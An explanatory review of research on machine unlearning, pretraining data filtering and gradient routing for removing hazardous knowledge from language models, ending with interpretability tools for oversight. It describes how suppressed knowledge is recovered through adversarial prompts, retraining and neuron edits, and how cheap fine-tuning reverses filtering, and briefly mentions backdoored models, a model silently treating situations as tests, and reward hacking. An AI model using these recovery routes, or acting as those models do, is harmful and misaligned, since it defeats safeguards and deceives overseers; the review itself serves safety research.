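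Researchers could avoid this problem by creating memorized images on purpose. Chavhan and colleagues did this on a small scale by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a set of photographs in which 100 images each appeared 50 times. An extraction test found that the model had memorized eight of them. Researchers could train generators of several sizes with the same text encoder and data, repeating some images often enough that every model memorizes the same ones. They could then measure how much of each model they had to change before no input they tried could reproduce a memorized image, and how much the change damaged everything else.

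## Does unlearning remove knowledge from a language model or hide it?

Pruning stopped Stable Diffusion from copying memorized images on request but left most of those images recoverable, and unlearning can do the same to facts in a language model. A model may stop answering questions about a subject because it no longer has the information, or because something now keeps the information from reaching the output. Someone who only asks the original questions can't tell which has happened. A developer who wants real removal therefore needs three tests:

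1. The model stops answering questions about the chosen knowledge.
2. Related abilities survive. For example, a model that no longer helps with cyberattacks should still help a programmer fix a security flaw.
3. The knowledge doesn't return when someone rephrases the question or retrains the model a little.

Enough retraining can teach a model almost anything, so the third test needs a baseline. The fairest one is a similar model that never learned the material. If the unlearned model picks up the material much more easily than the baseline model does, it must have kept some of the knowledge.

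Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested this without a second model. They retrained unlearned models on some of the supposedly unlearned facts, then asked about others that couldn't be inferred from the first group. If a model has unlearned the birthplaces of 100 unrelated people, and retraining on 50 of them also brings back the other 50, the retraining can't have taught it those, so they must still have been in the weights. Accuracy on the second group returned to 88% of its original level, according to a Chinese press report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

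### How the methods work

Most unlearning methods retrain the model on a "forget set" of examples to remove, usually together with a "retain set" of examples to preserve. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang et al., 2025) sorts these methods into three groups. The first, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training, so each step makes the text in the forget set less probable. The second, preference optimization, treats the original answers as bad responses. The third changes the model's internal states instead of its answers. RMU, the best-known method in this group, pushes the states for text in the forget set towards a fixed random direction, so later layers receive nonsense.

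Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a common example of the second group. Let p be the probability that the model now gives to an answer in the forget set, and p₀ the probability it gave before unlearning. After some rearrangement, the loss that NPO minimizes is the average over the forget set of

L = (2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where β is a constant, which Lee and colleagues set to 0.5. The loss falls as p falls, but it also flattens out. At the start, when p equals p₀, NPO pushes the log-probability of the answer down with a strength of 1. Once the answer is 100 times less likely than before, the strength is about 0.18, and at 10,000 times less likely it is about 0.02. Plain gradient ascent keeps pushing with a strength of 1 however improbable the answer has become, which helps explain why it often damages the rest of the model.

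This loss depends on the current model only through the probability it gives the answer. Erasing a fact would lower that probability, but so would blocking the fact just before the output, and the loss doesn't favor either. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) argue in *SoK* that surveys of unlearning usually sort methods by technique and overlook the intention behind them.

Other methods change only the prompt, for instance by adding examples with wrong answers, so they can't remove anything from the model's weights. Some researchers also use editing methods such as AlphaEdit for unlearning.

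### Does it help to train only the right neurons?

A localized method looks for the weights that hold the knowledge and trains only those, in the hope of preserving what is stored elsewhere. Lee and colleagues tested this on TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. They trained two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, on the whole benchmark, then tried to make each model forget a tenth of it, called the forget set. They used three published methods to rank neurons by relevance to the forget set, trained only the value vectors of the top 10%, and compared the results with those for a random 10%.

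Researchers can usually make a model forget more by accepting more damage, so comparing two methods at a single point can be misleading. Lee and colleagues therefore blended the weights of the original and unlearned models in steps of 5%. At each step they measured how much of an answer the model could still reproduce:

extraction strength = 1 − k/n

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer, and k is how many of them the model must be given before it completes the rest correctly. For a ten-token answer, extraction strength is 0.8 if the model needs two tokens and 0.1 if it needs nine. A good method lowers extraction strength on the forget set and keeps it high on the retain set. The table shows an overall score for this trade-off, where higher is better and 1 is perfect.

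| Method for choosing neurons | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | 0.582 |
| Activation strength | 0.522 | 0.542 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | 0.508 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | 0.517 |

Random neurons did best in both models. They also did best on a second measure, which compares forgetting when the model has lost 5% of its usefulness on other questions. In follow-up tests with 5% of the neurons, or with RMU in place of NPO, WAGLE did slightly better than random neurons on the first measure but worse on the second.

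The three methods might have picked the wrong neurons. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues decided in advance where the knowledge would go. They trained a model on the retain set, then froze everything except a random 10% of the value vectors and trained only those on the forget set. They then tried to remove the forget set in two ways, by changing only that 10% and by changing a different 10%.

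Knowing where the knowledge was stored made no clear difference to unlearning. With NPO in the Llama model, the score was 0.619 for the correct neurons and 0.625 for the others. Lee and colleagues made 16 such comparisons, covering four loss functions, two models and two measures, and none of the differences was close to statistically significant. They conclude that unlearning doesn't depend on changing one particular set of parameters.

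This is strong evidence about the first two tests. But when Lee and colleagues trained the other 10%, the neurons that had learned the forget set didn't change. The training must have counteracted them from elsewhere in the model, much as a ROME edit can outweigh a fact that other layers still store. So a model can seem to forget facts, and keep its other knowledge, without any change to the weights that learned those facts. The scores measure what a model can reproduce straight after unlearning, so they don't show whether the knowledge would return more easily if those weights were left unchanged than if they were trained.

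### Location and lasting removal

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, also planted knowledge in known weights, and they did test whether it came back. They further trained two OLMo models, with one billion and seven billion parameters, on personal details of invented people, such as email addresses and phone numbers. They split the people into six groups, and training on each group's details could change only that group's own random 5% of the eligible weights. Unlearning methods had to remove the details of people from three groups and keep those of people from the other three, so a perfectly targeted method would change only 15% of the eligible weights.

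To score precision, Boglioni and colleagues compared pairs of weights, one inside the target and one outside, and calculated how often the method had changed the inside one more. Random changes would score 0.5. On email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO, a simpler version of NPO, scored highest of three existing methods, at 0.515. It suppressed the addresses well but barely distinguished the weights that held them from the rest. For comparison, the researchers built a basic method called OracleGrad and gave it the true location. It scored 0.915.

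They then retrained each unlearned model on details of other people and counted how many of 100 forgotten people's email addresses came back. A large share came back after unlearning with AlphaEdit or MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO, and the fewest after OracleGrad. For numerical details, SimNPO prevented recovery as well as OracleGrad.

This suggests that targeting the right weights makes removal last longer, at least for some kinds of information. But OracleGrad also used a different loss function from the methods it beat, which may explain some of the benefit. Applying its loss to a random 15% of the weights, similar to Lee and colleagues' test with a random 10%, would show how much came from the choice of weights.

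Both experiments put knowledge in arbitrary places, which ordinary training presumably doesn't do. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) studied facts that models had learned in ordinary training, and chose where to intervene based on what each component does. Their account of recall resembles Meng and colleagues' account. Feed-forward layers look up an athlete's sport when the model processes the name, and later components extract it for the answer. Guo and colleagues argue that methods such as causal tracing, which look for large effects on the output, tend to find the extraction step. Training that step to give a different answer would leave "basketball" in the running state, so the model might still use it to answer another kind of question.

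To find the lookup layers, Guo and colleagues trained probes to predict the sport from each layer and noted where accuracy rose sharply. For facts too varied to sort into a few categories, they traced which feed-forward layers supplied information to the extraction components. They then fine-tuned three models of seven to nine billion parameters to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. They changed either the lookup layers, an equally large set of components found by causal tracing, or the whole model.

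The new answers carried over well to multiple-choice questions only in the models that Guo and colleagues had edited in the lookup layers. Following Deeb and Roger's design, they also retrained the models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Models edited through causal tracing recovered as much as 63% of the lost information, compared with about 20% for models edited in the lookup layers. Probes supported this explanation, because they could still detect the true sport of almost every athlete in the early layers of the models edited through causal tracing.

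The difference in recovery comes from one task, in which the researchers changed the sport of every basketball player. Retraining on half of the players restored the rest, because the model could generalize from one player to another. On the more varied facts, retraining brought back very little under any of the approaches, so it couldn't show which was best. The lookup region is also a group of whole feed-forward layers, so the result supports localization only if a region that large counts as local.

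Guo and colleagues present their findings as a partial answer to Hase and colleagues, who had found that causal tracing was a poor guide to where an edit would work. Guo and colleagues agree about causal tracing but think other kinds of localization can help. Their results and those of Lee and colleagues are easier to reconcile than they appear. Changes to many different parts of a model can stop it from stating a fact, so location matters little if that is the only goal. Location seems to matter more when the model must still withhold the answer under new questions or after further training.

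### A small switch for a large store

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what unlearning does inside publicly available models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

The usual test for these models has 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each answered with a letter from A to D. Some of the unlearned models scored close to 25%, about what guessing would score. Shone and Dunlap instead compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. According to 凤凰网, 14 of the 23 unlearned models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

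凤凰网 describes two kinds of hiding. In one, text about cybersecurity acts as a trigger that disrupts the model's internal processing. The methods that looked most successful on the usual test worked this way. A trigger that responds to the subject in general might also disrupt harmless questions about security, which would fail the second test. In the other kind, the answer seems to form partway through the network, and layers near the output suppress it. Gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO all had this effect. They increased the activity of neurons that normally respond to all kinds of text by a factor of 3 to 50.

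In several of the models, returning a few dozen neurons to their earlier behavior made some of the suppressed answers rank first again. Each model has about 460,000 neurons, so the suppression depended on roughly one in 10,000.

Those few dozen neurons are unlikely to contain all the model's hacking knowledge. 凤凰网 reports that in the first part of the study, 15 of 18 test facts each required changes to between 44 and 273 neurons before the model got them wrong. The few dozen neurons probably control whether the model can use knowledge that is spread over many others.

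So a change to a model can be highly localized even if the knowledge it affects is not. This makes some evidence for localization less convincing, because a few neurons that turn a subject on and off may only control access to the knowledge, not store it. It also means that as models grow, their knowledge could become easier to suppress but no easier to remove.

An example from the first part suggests what real disruption of a fact might look like. When Shone and Dunlap altered the neurons involved in recalling who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges, another Latin American writer, instead of Gabriel García Márquez. It had lost the specific answer but kept enough related knowledge to produce a plausible one. By contrast, in the 14 unlearned models, the right answer mostly still ranked above the alternatives.

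The count of 14 may be too low, because unlearning could also have hidden knowledge in the other nine models in a way that affects the ranking. In models unlearned with K-FADE or CUT, the right answer ranked first on only 32% to 47% of questions. After the researchers canceled one shift that unlearning had caused in the models' internal states, the share rose to between 72% and 84%. On the other hand, a model may rank an answer first because it sounds more sensible than the alternatives. Testing a model that never saw the material would show how often that happens.

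### Recovery with prompts alone

Retraining a model or altering its neurons requires access to the weights, or at least permission to fine-tune. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) investigated how much unlearned information an ordinary user could recover just by asking in different ways. The researchers trained a three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on TOFU's data about invented authors, then applied six unlearning methods to it.

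Two of the methods changed only the prompt and did poorly even on the standard test, Forget Quality. This test compares the model's behavior on the forget set with that of a model trained only on the retain set, and a score near 1 means that the two models are hard to tell apart. When the task was to forget a tenth of the authors, the prompt-based methods scored 0.001 and 0.006, so Gupta and colleagues tested only the other four methods for recovery.

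The test used 40 questions about two authors. A second language model wrote and revised adversarial prompts in eight styles, and a third scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct information it contained. Any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

| Method | Forget Quality | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
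| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | | 87.5% |

By this measure, unlearning hardly protected the information. SimNPO scored almost perfectly on the standard test, but its recovery rate was only about 13 percentage points below the unprotected model's. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), a summary of the work for a wider audience, describes this as a gap between information that looks forgotten and information that resists recovery.

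The recovery rates are probably too high. Gupta and colleagues had a person check ten of the automated decisions, and the person disagreed with three. The scoring model had counted two plausible but wrong answers as recoveries and missed one real recovery. A model can also guess some answers correctly. One of the paper's examples of successful recovery is that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which someone could infer from the name.

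How much this matters depends on what a model never trained on information about the authors would score. If it would score close to 0%, NPO's reduction from 87.5% to 72.8% is only 17% of what complete removal would achieve. If it would score 60% through guesses and generous marking, the same reduction is 53%. Gupta and colleagues compare their results with the unprotected model, so they show that unlearning made little difference to the recovery rate, but not how much information was left.

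For all four methods, the recovery rate was lowest on multiple-choice prompts. This fits Shone and Dunlap's finding that choosing a letter can be a poor test of what a model still knows. When the researchers translated the original questions into seven other languages without making them adversarial, only about 3% of the answers revealed the information. They measured this by how many words an answer shared with the correct one, which could miss right answers in a different language. They caution against comparing the figure directly with the recovery rates in the table.

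The answers that resurfaced also differed between methods, with correlations ranging from about zero to 0.29. If some facts were harder to remove regardless of method, the same ones should have resurfaced each time. Different methods may therefore leave different facts exposed, although errors by the scoring model would also weaken the correlations.

### Is unlearning harder in larger models?

The effect of model size on unlearning is largely untested. Gupta and colleagues used a single model with three billion parameters, and Lee and colleagues, like Guo and colleagues, used only models with seven to nine billion. Boglioni and colleagues applied the same methods at one billion and seven billion parameters, but the smaller model comes from the OLMo 2 family and the larger one from OLMo 3, which has no one-billion-parameter version. The larger model had also memorized more of the planted details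 to begin with. At least one of their results doesn't look like an effect of size. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the larger model, although it was easy to reverse in almost every other case.

Unlearning could plausibly become easier or harder as models grow. Larger models may have more specific neurons, which would let a developer suppress one subject with less harm to related subjects. But they may also store more copies of a fact or have more ways to retrieve it, and unlearning could more easily miss some of these.

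Retraining results would be difficult to compare across model sizes, because a larger model may learn any new material from fewer examples. It could then seem to recover forgotten knowledge faster when it was relearning the facts. Each unlearned model would need to be compared with a model of the same size that had never learned them.

### When hiding is enough

A developer may not need to remove knowledge if users can't alter the model. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) points out that attacks that depend on the weights don't work on a model available only through a company's interface. The exception is a company that lets customers fine-tune its models, and the paper cites evidence that fine-tuning on a few unrelated examples can almost completely undo unlearning. A company that offers no fine-tuning can treat suppression as one safeguard among several, and can retrain the model if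 users find a way around it.

This is a good reason to keep using methods that only hide knowledge, but they still need to pass the third test. Gupta and colleagues recovered answers using only prompts, so a company would need to show that its suppression holds up under determined questioning. Even then, suppression would protect the knowledge only while the weights stayed private. It also does little for someone who has asked a company to delete their personal data, since the company's own engineers could still recover it.

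## Can training put knowledge where it can be removed, or keep it out?

Unlearning begins after a model has learned the hazardous material. A developer who still controls the training can act earlier, by choosing which weights will learn the material and deleting them afterwards. Lee et al. and Boglioni et al. planted knowledge in chosen weights to test unlearning methods, and the same idea can serve as a safeguard. The developer can also leave the material out of the training data, so that there is no location to find.

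### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, a model predicts the next token, a backward pass calculates how each weight contributed to the error, and every weight then changes slightly to reduce it. The gradient of a weight gives the direction and size of this change. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed masking some gradients depending on what the model is reading. In simplified form, the update to a weight w after a training example z is

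w ← w − η · m(w, z) · ∂L(z)/∂w

where L is the error, η is the step size and m is a mask that the developer chooses. If m is 1, the weight learns from the example as usual. If m is 0, the example can't change it.

In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 28 million parameters on children's stories and tried to remove what it knew about forests:

1. They labeled every story that contained a word such as "forest" or "tree", about 20% of the data.
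2. They added new neurons to some of the model's layers.
3. They trained the whole model from scratch. On selected words in the labeled stories, they reduced or even reversed learning in the original parts of those layers, which left most of the learning to the new neurons.
4. They deleted the new neurons and trained the model briefly on other stories to repair the damage.

When every forest story was labeled, filtering those stories out of the training data withstood retraining best. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of the model's knowledge of forest stories than filtering did. It also made the model worse at other stories, and more so as more data was routed.

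Cloud and colleagues attribute the tolerance for missing labels to an effect they call absorption. Training on the labeled stories makes the new neurons represent forests. Those neurons also respond to unlabeled forest stories and reduce the model's prediction error on them, so training on those stories changes the other weights less. In another model, the researchers routed only the word "California" to a single number in the running state, but that number also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

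In their largest test, on a model with 700 million parameters, they routed 20 words related to virology, such as "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary educational web pages, so it initially did more harm to the knowledge they wanted to keep. They then gave the model 32 steps of ordinary training and retrained it on two virology examples. Its loss was still 0.18 above the original on virology but only 0.03 above on ordinary pages. The method did separate virology from other knowledge, but much less than the initial 1.69 increase suggests.

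### Reserving weights for one subject

Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version called Selective GradienT Masking (SGTM). Cloud and colleagues had blocked gradients as they passed through activations, which also disturbs learning elsewhere and still lets some unreserved weights learn from the target material. SGTM masks the gradients of the weights themselves and treats three kinds of text differently:

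- For text with a label for the target subject, the whole model makes the prediction, but only the reserved weights learn from it.
- For text with a harmless label, the reserved weights are zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- For text with no label, all the weights take part and learn.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. A second copy with those weights intact can go to trusted users.

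Shilov and colleagues first tried to remove Spanish from a model with 64 million parameters that had trained on stories in English and Spanish. They hid the labels of some Spanish text and measured how much of it the unreserved weights learned:

leakage = equivalent Spanish tokens / unlabeled Spanish tokens

Leakage is the amount of Spanish text an ordinary model would need to match the model's Spanish skill after the deletion, divided by the amount of unlabeled Spanish the model saw. In one run, the model saw 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens but, after the deletion, predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000, so leakage was about 0.7%. Under filtering, leakage would be 100% by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

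Leakage fell steadily as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. The number of reserved neurons and attention heads stayed the same, so they made up a smaller share of the larger models. But the larger models also trained on more data, so we can't attribute the trend to size alone. Even the largest model was tiny by current standards.

Shilov and colleagues ran a more realistic test by training a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the text, and many other articles presumably contained some biology. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of performance on other subjects, the SGTM model did worse on biology than either filtered model. On general subjects, it performed as if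 it had lost about 5% of its training compute.

They then retrained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model. This took 13 million biology tokens for the model unlearned with RMU, 85 million for the weakly filtered model, and 92 million each for the SGTM and strictly filtered models. The SGTM model was slightly worse in general, which could have slowed its relearning. When the researchers compared it with filtered models of equal general ability, its later progress matched that of the weakly filtered model. SGTM therefore seems about as durable as filtering.

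### Removable modules

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended gradient routing to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module for each subject to every feed-forward layer. The virology module is active and learns whenever the model trains on labeled virology text. The main part of the model also learns from some of that text, because preventing this completely would make the module less useful. A developer can later switch any combination of modules on or off, so four modules give 16 versions of the model from one training run.

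The GRAM experiments used models with 800 million parameters, trained on general text plus four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A compute ratio measured how much knowledge of a subject remained after its module was switched off. A ratio of 0.6 means the model predicts text on the subject as well as an ordinary model that has completed 60% of its training. With complete labels, GRAM closely matched separate models trained on filtered data. With labels on only half the data, the ratio for removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering.

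Much of a small model's ability to predict a virology paper is general skill with English, which no module removes, so the ratio can still be 0.60 after the developer has removed virology. Filtering and GRAM both looked more effective in larger models. From 50 million to five billion parameters, the gap between the restricted models and an ordinary one widened on removed subjects and stayed small on the others. Roland and colleagues suggest that the role of general skill also explains this trend, because as models grow, more of their improvement on virology comes from virology texts, and the restricted models miss that part.

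The trend is promising, but Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at two billion and five billion parameters. Their retraining test was mild, using about 500,000 tokens for each subject at every model size. That is less than 1% of what Shilov and colleagues needed to restore biology knowledge, and it becomes a smaller fraction of the training data as the models grow. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether the separation survives the further training that turns a model into a chatbot.

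### Leaving the material out

Filtering doesn't depend on whether knowledge is localized, because the developer changes the training data instead of the weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering could keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of a model. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters and the same architecture as the Pythia model of that size.

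Their filter worked in two stages. A keyword search flagged any document with at least two terms from a list, and a small language model then judged the flagged documents. The two stages together used less than 1% of the computing power for training. A stronger version skipped the second stage and discarded every document the search flagged, which was 8% to 9% of the total.

The filtered models scored about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. On questions about hazardous biology, they did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues had first removed questions that a model could answer using shortcuts, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test.

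The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid the safeguards added after training. In the University of Oxford (2025) announcement of the study, co-author Stephen Casper said the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

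That description was too strong, because anyone with suitable data can train a model on what it missed. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100 in computing. The data could cost far more. O'Brien and colleagues note that the datasets and tests they drew on had cost over $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect.

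Filtering can also remove individual tokens instead of whole documents, so that a harmless article could lose one hazardous sentence and keep the rest. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and training models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. With token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Both methods became more effective as models grew, but even a small increase in the rate of labeling errors made token filtering much weaker.

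### Selective but cheap to reverse

Maiwald and colleagues, some of them at the UK AI Security Institute, studied filtering in models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Such models can help design vaccines and drugs, but might also help someone design a dangerous virus. The researchers trained versions of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, at five sizes from eight million to three billion parameters. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, about 4.8% of the entries.

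Filtering barely changed how well the models predicted the sequences of non-viral proteins, but its effect on viral proteins grew with each increase in model size. At three billion parameters, filtering also weakened predictions of which mutations damage viral proteins, lowering the correlation between predicted and measured effects by 0.124 on average.

The drop varied widely between viruses. It was 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but only 0.018 for the influenza family. Filtering generally had the largest effect on the viruses that the unfiltered model predicted best.

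Larger filtered models can also know more than smaller ones even as the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 in the unfiltered models and by 0.071, or 36% as much, in models trained without viral proteins. A developer who cares about a model's absolute capability should therefore not rely on the gap alone.

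Fine-tuning on viral proteins restored almost all the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. The model with three billion parameters needed three to six times as much computing as the one with 650 million. If computing kept growing in proportion to size, restoring a model 100 times larger than the biggest would cost about $5,000 to $8,000. The true figure could be higher, since the cost grew faster than size among the smaller models.

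The two studies disagree about how relearning changes with model size. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of their original training, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more. This may be partly because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more original training data, which makes any fixed amount of fine-tuning a smaller share, whereas Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount.

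### A very large model with less hacking data

Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in October 2026, is far larger than any model in these experiments. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed hacking material from the training data before releasing the weights, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the new one still improved by 48 percentage points, instead of 57.5.

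This probably doesn't test filtering from the start of training. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model has the same 2.8-trillion-parameter base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, the base model could already have contained a lot of knowledge about hacking. The later training also made the model much better at programming, and someone who can find and fix a bug in a program has much of the skill needed to exploit one.

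### How a model could rebuild what is missing

Cloud and colleagues point out that general biology contains much of what a person would need to make a biological weapon. A narrow filter leaves that biology in the training data, and a filter broad enough to remove it would make the model useless for biology.

A model might still learn from passages that the filter missed. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents, although its developers had tried to train it only on English. Larger models usually learn more from each example, so they could learn more from a few missed passages. Rathi and Radford therefore suggest that the benefit of filtering might shrink in sufficiently capable models, even though it grew throughout the range they tested.

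A model might also work out missing facts from related ones. Reasoning can't recover a random password, but a good chemist may be able to derive a reaction from general principles. Maiwald and colleagues provide some evidence of this kind of transfer. They fine-tuned a filtered model to predict mutations only in non-viral proteins, and its performance on viral proteins improved enough to close 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model. On a separate set of viral tests, it closed 33% of the gap. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training, so it stayed ahead.

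The same study also suggests that such transfer has limits. When the researchers removed data on only some virus families, performance on the remaining families hardly changed. The models seemed to need data from a family to predict its sequences well. However, these are fairly small models that recognize patterns in sequences, and a language model that can reason in writing may be better at filling gaps.

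Finally, someone can give the model the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. Their filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text, prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood both fine-tuning and access to the summaries. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person who can already find the right paper may gain little from having a model read it.

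### Keeping facts in a separate memory

Some architectures are designed to keep knowledge separate from general language skill without needing labels for hazardous text. *LoKiFormer* (2026) describes a seven-billion-parameter language model with a dedicated memory divided into "knowledge fields". To test whether the memory could be edited, the researchers set the weights of individual fields in one layer to zero and measured accuracy on five subjects from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Zeroing a field affected accuracy on the subject it mainly served and also on related subjects.

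This tests only the immediate effect of deletion, not whether the model could recover the knowledge. An academic subject such as politics is also much broader than instructions for making a weapon.

The memory can also be outside the model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model on filtered data and give it access to a database of sensitive research only when it is helping trusted users. The company could then delete a document from the database without changing any weights. This works only if the company controls access to the model, and only for knowledge that the filtered model can't reconstruct.

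### Choosing between them

The table compares the main options. The relearning figures come from different tests, so they are only a rough guide to which approach is more durable.

| Approach | What developers must know in advance | Cost | Effect of missing labels | Resistance to relearning | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved weights (SGTM) | The subject, labels for some of the data, and how many weights to reserve | About 5% of training compute | Small, with leakage of up to 2% when 40% of the material had no label | 92 million tokens, about the same as filtering | 254 million parameters |
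| Removable modules (GRAM) | The same, for each subject | No extra training compute, but slightly larger feed-forward layers | Much smaller than for filtering | Close to filtering in a mild test | 5 billion |
| Filtering documents | The subject and labels for all the data | Under 1% of compute, some harmless text, and a new training run for each version | The model learns from whatever the filter misses | Up to 305 million tokens | 6.9 billion |
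| Filtering tokens | The same, for each token | A small classifier and a new training run for each version | Large, even at low error rates | 13 times as many tokens as after RMU | 1.8 billion |
| Filtering viral proteins | Which proteins are viral | A new training run for each version | Not measured | Reversed for under $80 | 3 billion |
| Separate memory (*LoKiFormer*) | Which fields hold the subject | A new architecture | Not measured | Not measured | 7 billion |

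Training steps are a misleading way to compare the two tests, because each step used about 260,000 biology tokens in the SGTM test and about 30,000 in the document filtering test. SGTM resisted relearning for 350 steps and document filtering for up to 10,000, a difference of almost 30 times in steps but only about threefold in tokens. The models also differed greatly in size.

A developer with reliable labels who needs only one version of a model has little reason to use anything more complicated than filtering. Gradient routing makes more sense when labels are incomplete or when some users have a legitimate need for the removed knowledge. Before releasing the model, the developer would have to delete the reserved weights or modules from the files, since anyone who downloaded the files could otherwise switch them back on.

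## What would more distributed knowledge mean for oversight?

Once a model is trained, a safety team or outside auditor can no longer choose where its knowledge is stored. They may want to read what the model is representing at a given moment, verify that it lacks some piece of hazardous knowledge, or change what it knows. Spreading knowledge over more of the network does little to prevent them from reading the model's representations, but it makes it much harder to verify that the model lacks specific knowledge and makes precise changes more likely to cause side effects.

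### Reading a signal that is spread out

Suppose that half of a set of prompts concern cyberattacks, and that 100 neurons each respond slightly more to those prompts, by 0.2 standard deviations. Using one neuron, we could classify about 54% of the prompts correctly. If the neurons' random variation is independent, the sum of all 100 activations differs by 2 standard deviations between the two kinds of prompt, which is enough to classify about 84% correctly. A probe can therefore detect something that no single neuron reliably reveals, although combining neurons helps less if they tend to vary together.

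In the second part of their neuron study, Shone and Dunlap tested how well individual neurons work as detectors of harmful text without any training. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons in open-weight models, using the passages that activated each neuron most, automated descriptions, and what each neuron adds to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. We would expect this if the signal is partly spread out, since a trained classifier can combine many weak clues. But a classifier also learns from the labels exactly what counts as harmful, so the gap doesn't measure how distributed the signal is. Neurons are most useful to an auditor who has no labeled examples.

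Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to audit models that researchers had deliberately given a flaw. Some had backdoors, which produce unwanted behavior only when a trigger appears in the prompt. Others had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, or had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs. Comparing each neuron with the same neuron in the original model helped an auditor find the hidden behavior, partly because fine-tuning reused functions that the neurons already had. An auditor needs the original model to make this comparison.

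Other tools take in a whole activation vector, so it doesn't matter how many neurons contributed to it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model represented a situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee a truthful description, so the researchers checked their findings with independent methods.

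Probes can also run while a model works. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating instead of doing the task.

### From taking models apart to monitoring them

Interpretability teams have moved towards this kind of work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now focuses on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially monitoring for misalignment not stated in a model's output and finding the causes of unwanted behavior.

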